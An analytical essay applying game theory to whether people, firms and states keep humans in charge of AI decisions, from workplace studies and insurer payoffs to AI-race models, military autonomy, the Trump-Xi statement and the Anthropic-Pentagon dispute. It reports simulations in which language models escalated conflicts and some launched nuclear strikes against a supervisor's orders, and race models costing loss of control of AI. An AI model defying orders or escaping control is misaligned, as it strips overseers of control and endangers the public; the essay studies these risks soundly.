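In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) found that the prospect of disapproval also affects paid work. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. The freelancers knew that the evaluator was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task.

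The freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good record didn't remove the effect. Their fears of being judged for relying on AI had some basis, because when returning freelancers rated one another, they marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on being paired with an accurate colleague.

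The freelancers gained by relying on the AI in private but held back in public because they feared a penalty. This looks like a costly restraint norm, except that the restraint benefited nobody. It reduced the quality of the work, much as the penalties in the blue and green experiment kept people choosing a colour they no longer wanted. A norm can make each person who follows it worse off without solving a prisoner's dilemma.

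### Does the penalty fade as AI use spreads?

The models of a costly norm assumed that the penalty for delegating is proportional to the share who do not delegate. Two experiments on code review, in which programmers check each other's work, allow a rough test of this assumption.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, describe an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where 41% of the engineers had adopted AI. On average, reviewers rated engineers' competence 0.31 standard deviations lower if the engineers had used AI. Nearly all of this gap came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. They rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower, while reviewers who had adopted AI rated them only 0.02 lower.

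If these two figures stayed fixed as AI spread, the average penalty at 41% adoption would be 0.59 × 0.46 + 0.41 × 0.02, or about 0.28, which is close to what the study found. At 98% adoption it would be about 0.03. Butler and colleagues ran an experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the 447 participating engineers used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. Authors labelled as using AI were rated 0.07 standard deviations less competent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Labelling an author as junior did lower the ratings, so the engineers did not ignore labels altogether.

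The match with *p*·*x* is striking, but it rests on two companies in different countries. Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI label. Adopters may also be people who never disapproved of AI, in which case the penalty will shrink only if those who do disapprove adopt it too or leave. Other researchers ran thirteen experiments, which Butler and colleagues contrast with their own, and came to expect the penalty to persist. Most importantly, the human author remained responsible for the code, so the experiments concern stigma against using AI as a tool. That stigma can disappear while the norm of human authority remains.

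Freelancers already seem to regard the risk of being penalized for using AI as small. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), they thought they were unlikely to meet one of the few clients who strongly oppose AI, and that the productivity gains outweighed the risk. About 66% of freelancers believed they were allowed to use AI, while 78% of clients said they would permit it, though this gap could be due to chance.

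Other people's choices may matter even without punishment. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), people imagined relying on AI or on a human. Choosing the AI led to more regret on average, but the difference was smaller where using AI was the norm. Someone who wants to avoid regret may therefore delegate to AI only once enough others do, as someone who fears a penalty might.

The evidence suggests that individuals gain from using AI at work but are deterred by penalties that weaken as more people adopt it. A norm against using AI can therefore collapse once enough people use it. This conclusion is moderately firm for AI used as a tool, but much weaker for whether a person or the AI has the final say.

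### Users who stop deciding

People can hand decisions in their private lives to chatbots even when they have no rival to keep up with. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, across 50 or even 100 exchanges, and seemed to send what Claude wrote.

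Users rated the conversations that risked such problems more highly than average, though some who had sent Claude's messages later regretted it. When someone enjoys handing over a decision today and regrets it next month, their present and later interests conflict, whether or not other people write their own messages. This evidence fairly clearly favours neither game, since nothing in these conversations depends on keeping up with others.

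Competition could become a factor later. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who let AI shape their judgements might outperform people who work without it, so that a growing share of important work no longer reflects human values. This effect has not yet been measured. Among conversations that users rated, problematic ones seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed.

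Users can also lose authority without deciding to give it up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. The agents ask for permission so often that people start approving requests without paying attention. Programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to check.

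Keeping authority over decisions gets harder the longer someone has used AI, whatever anyone else does. A doctor who has approved 10,000 recommendations may find the next one harder to judge than the first. If this happens to many doctors, real authority can turn into nominal sign-off across the profession. That can look like the collapse of a norm, even though no doctor has influenced another.

### When is a person worth paying for?

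Mistakes cost companies money, which gives them a reason to keep people in charge. Suppose an insurer pays $150 for a doctor to settle a disputed claim and $10 for software to do it, so delegating saves $140. The software wrongly refuses a few more claims than the doctor would. If all the insurer's rivals use doctors, each extra wrongful refusal costs it $10,000, made up of $6,000 in appeals and damages and $4,000 in lost business from customers who switch to those rivals. If every rival delegates, those customers have nowhere better to go, and the cost is only $6,000.

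| Extra wrongful refusals per 100 claims | Cost per claim if all rivals keep | Cost per claim if all rivals delegate | Insurer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300 | $180 | keep, whatever rivals do |
| 2 | $200 | $120 | keep if at least a quarter of rivals do |
| 1 | $100 | $60 | delegate, whatever rivals do |

If software makes three more mistakes per 100 claims than doctors do, self-interest alone is enough reason for insurers to keep doctors in charge. With two more, there are two stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt. With one more, each insurer gains by delegating whatever the others do, and the insurers are in a prisoner's dilemma if delegating also does enough damage to something they share. A market could therefore move from one game to another as its software improves, even if laws and attitudes stay the same. If software came to make fewer mistakes than doctors, errors and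 damages would become reasons to delegate, and customers' preference for a human decision would be the only reason to keep doctors in charge.

The protection also depends on who pays for the mistakes. If the insurer bore only a third of the cost and patients bore the rest, it would delegate even with three extra mistakes per 100 claims. Within a firm, an executive who expects to be blamed for an unchecked error may keep a person in charge even when delegating would be profitable on average. Zhu and colleagues expect uncertainty about blame to limit delegation in practice.

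Among the Microsoft engineers in the code-review experiment, 42% often used AI to write code, 13% always did, and 81% used it at least occasionally to review code. These figures don't measure who made the final decision, so a firm whose engineers use AI every day may still leave every decision to a person.

The volume of AI-written code could still weaken that person's authority. Suppose checking a day's code takes an engineer ten minutes. If AI lets each engineer produce 48 times as much code, checking it at the same pace would take eight hours. Engineers might well keep authority over the software's purpose, but they could hardly exercise it over every line.

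A firm may gain by automating the writing of code whatever its rivals do, because an engineer's time is just as valuable whether or not a competitor uses AI. It may also have people decide which code to accept simply because mistakes are expensive. The firm would then be weighing its own costs and quality, rather than following a coordination convention or a costly restraint norm. The evidence for this is thin, since a survey of engineers can't show what their employer would do if its rivals behaved differently. If firms drop human review as soon as models make fewer mistakes, then human involvement depended more on the models' limitations than on a norm.

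Public services don't compete for customers, but tight budgets can still give them a reason to delegate to AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes British police forces under pressure to do more with less. Older AI tools needed specialists and carefully labelled data, so forces adopted few of them and could test each one. With a general-purpose model, a new use takes little more than writing an instruction. A force that saves officers' time this way benefits regardless of what other forces do, while errors mostly harm suspects, victims and the public. The public might therefore have good reason to limit all forces' use of AI, even if the forces have no reason to restrain each other. The paper argues from how the technology works and doesn't measure the savings, so the gains are plausible but not demonstrated.

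### A profession with limited places

A prisoner's dilemma is easier to imagine in a profession whose members compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose 800 authors each submit one paper to a scientific conference that has room for 200. An author who uses AI to write two papers instead of one roughly doubles their expected number of acceptances, whatever the others do. If everyone does so, there are 1,600 submissions, a typical paper's chance of acceptance falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the authors can expect no more acceptances than before. They also have twice as many papers to review and perhaps understand less of what is in them.

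The conference could let authors use AI but limit how many papers each may submit, or require them to explain their work in person. An author who can't explain a proof has only nominal authority over it, so requiring explanations would discourage authors from leaving it to AI to understand their proofs.

A doubling of submissions to a real conference wouldn't establish a dilemma, because some of the additional papers might be good work that AI made possible, which would benefit other researchers. Establishing a dilemma would require measuring how much an individual author gains from using AI, and how many authors would refrain from using it if the rest did. Places are limited and authors can benefit from AI even if others don't use it, which suggests a dilemma rather than a convention, but without such measurements this remains a conjecture.

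### Duties that change the payoffs

A law can make delegation unprofitable even when every competitor wants to delegate, and it can also remove that obstacle in stages. Suppose a state runs a pilot in which a company's AI may prescribe a few mild skin treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

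If each review costs $20, the company pays $10,000 for the first 500 patients and very little per patient after that. Its private gain from delegating rises in steps that depend on its own number of patients, not on how many competitors have delegated. A pilot on these terms creates no threshold that would produce an abrupt flip. It could still encourage a race to sign up 500 patients. The reviews protect patients only if a physician who finds mistakes can halt or slow the programme.

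The European Union's AI Act instead imposes a standing duty. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output, avoid trusting it too much, and override or reverse its decisions. This comes closer to defining real authority than the many American insurance laws that require only human sign-off.

The duty changes a firm's payoff only to the extent that someone can detect a breach. Suppose a careful review costs $150, a nominal one costs $5, and the fine for nominal review is $1,000 per claim. A firm that cares only about money will pay for careful review if its chance of being caught is above 14.5%. An inspector who checks only that the screen has an override button will never catch a nominal review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers, rotating them before they tire, and designing systems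 that make people stop and think. These measures all make compliance more expensive, so a duty of real oversight also increases the temptation to evade it. Inspectors could use planted errors like those described earlier and fine firms for the ones their reviewers miss, which would make careful review worth paying for.

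## Which game do states play over human control of military decisions?

No inspector can fine a great power for letting software decide when to fire, so whether states keep such decisions with people depends heavily on what they would gain or lose by delegating them. Game theorists who write about states and AI have mostly studied whether states should race to build more powerful systems, which is a different choice. A state could win that race and still require an officer to approve every strike, and a state with no advanced AI could let a simple motion sensor fire its guns.

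The work on racing is still the best place to start, because researchers there have argued in detail over whether rival states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, which they usually call a trust dilemma.

### Is the race to build AI a prisoner's dilemma?

Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and RAND's researchers now apply it to AI. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a baseline pace of development or a faster one that neglects safety. The country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *z*. If either accelerates,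 both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as an AI that escapes control or a war between great powers.

By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first by ½ − *z*, but it also brings on the shared cost. It gains overall if

(½ − *z*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In both games, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because it bears the shared cost either way and accelerating at least restores its chances.

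Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *z* is one quarter, so that accelerating alone is worth 20 before the shared cost. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* = 10 and a stag hunt if *c* = 30. In the stag hunt, a country should hold back only if the chance that its rival will hold back is at least 20/30, or two thirds. This is the insurers' rule *p*·*x* ≥ *g*, with the shared danger in place of the penalty. Holding back saves a country from the danger only if its rival also holds back, so the danger no longer deters a country once its rival is racing.

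*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. So repeated play, which can support restraint between two patient insurers, doesn't help in every model. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries.

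Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think those dangers are already implicit in the case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Americans who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but conclude that the United States should not race. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project's data centres before the project is finished. A system that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)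 likewise warns of a preventive war by China and of dictators inside the United States.

The table gives one state's payoffs in these models, using the illustrative values above for the RAND model.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 | Stag hunt |
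| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if there is at least a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. They infer that even quite unreliable verification could sustain an agreement.

In another example from their paper, racing is the better choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, since a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. This is still a stag hunt, but holding back takes far more trust than in the table, because racing is almost as bad as ruin there and is safe nine times in ten here. Showing that a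 race is a stag hunt is therefore not enough to show that states can avoid it.

### When would a pause serve a state's own interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive the conditions for a race to superintelligence between two states that may be unequal. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that races becomes more likely to win but accepts a 15% chance that, if it does, its AI escapes control and costs both states *C*. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let *σ* measure the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause when

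*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))(1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following thresholds for *C*. A *C* of 2 means losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
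| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its laggard rival | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first row, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below 1.6 and in a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. These thresholds depend on the assumed 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. They seem low for a disaster that might end civilisation, but with a 5% risk, the first would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also assumes that states that pause can still win, which makes pausing more attractive.

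The gap between rivals also changes the game. For the leader and laggard in the table, when *C* is 2, the laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but since the laggard races, the leader does too. Both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but only the laggard is tempted to break an agreement to pause. If the lead is wider, so that the leader would win 88% of the time, the leader pauses at *C* = 2 even though the laggard races.

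Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters from experts, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, they concede that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm. But two states in a stag hunt may also race because each expects the other to, so heavy investment doesn't show that a government thinks the danger is small.

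### From racing to the use of force

In most of these cases, a state does better to race if its rival is racing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the state would also rather race alone than have nobody race, and a stag hunt if it would rather nobody raced. Similarly, a state that would rather be the only one to delegate military decisions to AI than have nobody delegate them is tempted to break any norm of human control. If it would rather nobody delegated them, it will keep the norm as long as it trusts its rival to keep it.

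The argument about shared danger also partly applies to human control of military decisions. According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its maker directly, whereas an ordinary weapon mainly harms the enemy and endangers its owner through the enemy's response. A weapon that fires by mistake may harm either side or bystanders, so which game states play can depend on the kind of weapon.

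The idea of a finish line carries over less well, because whoever builds superintelligence first may end the contest for good, whereas a state can delegate a decision this year and take it back the next. One version of Abraham and colleagues' model comes closer. In it, countries choose a pace and stick to it over many rounds, receiving a payoff in each until somebody builds AGI. To apply their formula to delegation, we can replace the arrival of AGI with a war. Suppose there is a 5% chance of war each year, and a state that delegates while its rival doesn't would gain 19 points if war came. If its rival keeps human control, the state will too, as long as delegating would lose it more than 1 point in each year of peace, for instance through accidents.

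That restraint might not last through a crisis. If an army can switch its drones to autonomous mode on the eve of war, it can avoid the accidents in peacetime and still have the advantage when fighting starts. Its peacetime behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it would do in war.

### Nuclear launch and drones

Suppose two nuclear powers each decide whether software may launch their missiles. Each state that delegates creates a small risk of a mistaken launch. Both states lose 10 points on average from this risk, because the other side would retaliate. If only one state delegates, it also gains 4 points, since it could respond before an attack destroyed its missiles, while the other loses a further 12, because its leaders may have too little time to decide. If both delegate, these effects of speed cancel out.

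Now suppose two armies decide whether attack drones may choose their own targets. The drones' mistakes mostly kill civilians, so each army that delegates lowers both armies' scores by only 2 points. If only one army delegates, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10, because drones that choose their own targets react faster and keep working when the enemy jams their radio link.

| Payoff to one state | Nobody delegates | It delegates alone | Both delegate | Only its rival delegates |
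|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | 0 | −6 | −20 | −22 |
| Attack drones | 0 | 8 | −4 | −12 |

The nuclear powers are in a stag hunt, since each would rather have nobody delegate military decisions to AI than be the only one to do so. Keeping human control is worthwhile for each power if the chance that its rival also keeps it is at least one quarter. The armies with drones are in a prisoner's dilemma, because delegating raises each army's payoff by 8 points whatever the other does.

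These numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter. If a nuclear power has submarines that would survive any attack, its leaders can take their time, and a faster rival does it less harm. If that harm were 8 instead of 12, keeping human control alone would be worth −18, which is better than the −20 from automating too, so the state would keep human control whatever its rival did. The race to build AI could remove this protection. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to threaten the forces that states rely on for retaliation, and leaders who feared losing those forces would have more reason to automate a launch.

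The risk of error matters just as much, and the evidence on it comes from simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played the leaders of countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The models in both studies are now old, and a simulated war has no victims, so the 10 points in the table can't come from these results. But the results give a government reason to doubt that software would make fewer mistakes than its officers.

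States can also lose real authority over nuclear weapons even when a person still gives the order. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme to connect military sensors and commanders, in which AI would sort and analyse incoming information with growing speed and autonomy. The programme's strategy includes links with nuclear command and control. A president who had six minutes to decide and saw only the software's summary of the evidence might have little more real authority than a doctor who clicks through a queue of claims.

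Air defence is harder to classify than attack drones. If a missile will arrive in 20 seconds and an officer needs 30 to approve a response, a state is better off automating its defence whether or not its enemy has automated anything. But two states that automated only their defences might both be safer, and they would then face no dilemma unless the automatic systems sometimes shot down airliners or wrongly identified an exercise as an attack, and the damage outweighed the protection.

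Many more countries can build drones than nuclear missiles. Roussel and colleagues expect a race among more than two states to leave less room for a pause. A similar problem may arise with drones, since any state that holds back has more rivals to worry about.

### What can a rival see?

To trust a rival's restraint, a state has to be able to observe it. Inspectors have solved hard versions of this problem for nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because researchers can't yet examine a neural network and produce evidence of how it will behave that other experts would all accept.

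Human control is even harder to observe than the software. The same drone can fly with or without a person approving each target, and the difference may be a single setting. A rival that saw the setting would still not know whether the operator had time to look at the target. Planting errors might reveal that an insurer's human reviews are only nominal, but no army would let a foreign power plant errors in its weapons during a war.

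Inspection can also be dangerous for the state that allows it. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much else. An inspector who learned how a drone chooses its targets might learn how to fool it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that the problem is worst for technology that is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart.

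By these standards, a superintelligence project would be relatively easy to monitor, because satellites could see its enormous data centres and states would not yet depend on it. Katzke and Futerman are much less hopeful about controlling AI in general, and they suggest separate agreements for systems such as autonomous drones. Their optimism about verification therefore doesn't extend to who decides on a strike.

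Better inspection would help more in the nuclear example than in the drone example. In the nuclear case, a state needs only a one in four chance that its rival is keeping human control to do the same, so even rough evidence could be enough. In the drone case, a state would want to delegate even if it knew for certain that its rival kept human control, so inspection could restrain it only by exposing it to retaliation.

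### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

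Those two statements describe different norms. A rule about "any" decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule about "major" actions might not. Being "involved" may also mean as little as a nominal sign-off. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi did call publicly for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation of the technology.

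A spoken promise reveals little about payoffs, because leaders can easily make one in any of the games. It might reassure the other side in a stag hunt, but leaders in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same promise and then break it. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If both governments see it that way, they expect to gain little by letting AI launch a major operation, which would fit the nuclear example. The word "major" would then leave out smaller and faster decisions, where they may expect to gain more from using AI. This interpretation relies heavily on one minister's choice of words.

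The two governments had put more in writing in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also says the two militaries would soon conclude a memorandum on preventing crises. The list contains nothing about human control of weapons. In a stag hunt, an incident channel could still support restraint by letting one side explain a malfunction before the other mistakes it for an attack or for evidence that its rival has delegated military decisions to AI.

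### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a week of UN talks in Geneva ended without a commitment to binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Scores of countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin in 2026. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, and any of them can block a decision.

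CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. States in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds everyone, as the hockey players did. A state in that position might still resist a binding rule if it believed that its rivals would cheat without anyone noticing. But a state might also resist because its weapons are superior and it expects to do better if everyone delegates than if nobody does. Such a state isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and better verification wouldn't change its mind.

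Support for a treaty is just as hard to interpret. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority in the UN General Assembly. Many of those states have no advanced autonomous weapons and would give up little by banning them. Their votes show that they want others to hold back, but every player wants that in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

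What armies do in war is better evidence than what diplomats say, though still incomplete. Activists told the Associated Press that forces have used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few cases so far. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in conflicts from Ukraine to Lebanon. If human control of drones were a pure coordination convention, the first army to abandon it would lose by acting differently from the others. The early users apparently expected to gain, which is evidence against a convention. The slow spread since then might reflect restraint, or the technology might still be expensive or unreliable.

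### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A legal dispute in the United States shows how a supplier can try to limit what a state delegates to AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month.

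The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. As of mid-November, the appeals court's ruling stood.

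The government's refusal shows that it wanted the option to delegate, or at least didn't want a contractor to decide the matter. An army might insist on that option and still require an officer to approve every strike. It might also want the option only in case an enemy delegates first, which would be a sensible precaution in a stag hunt. The judges had to decide whether the government could treat a supplier as a security risk, and their ruling doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons would give the United States an advantage.

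The case is better evidence about firms' payoffs than about states'. Anthropic held to its restrictions at the risk of losing government business, which looks like costly restraint, though the company may have expected to gain customers or keep employees who approved. If a rival supplier offers a similar model without conditions, the military can still delegate decisions to AI, and only the company that refused loses business. One firm's restraint could limit what the military does only if its model were hard to replace or enough other suppliers insisted on the same terms.
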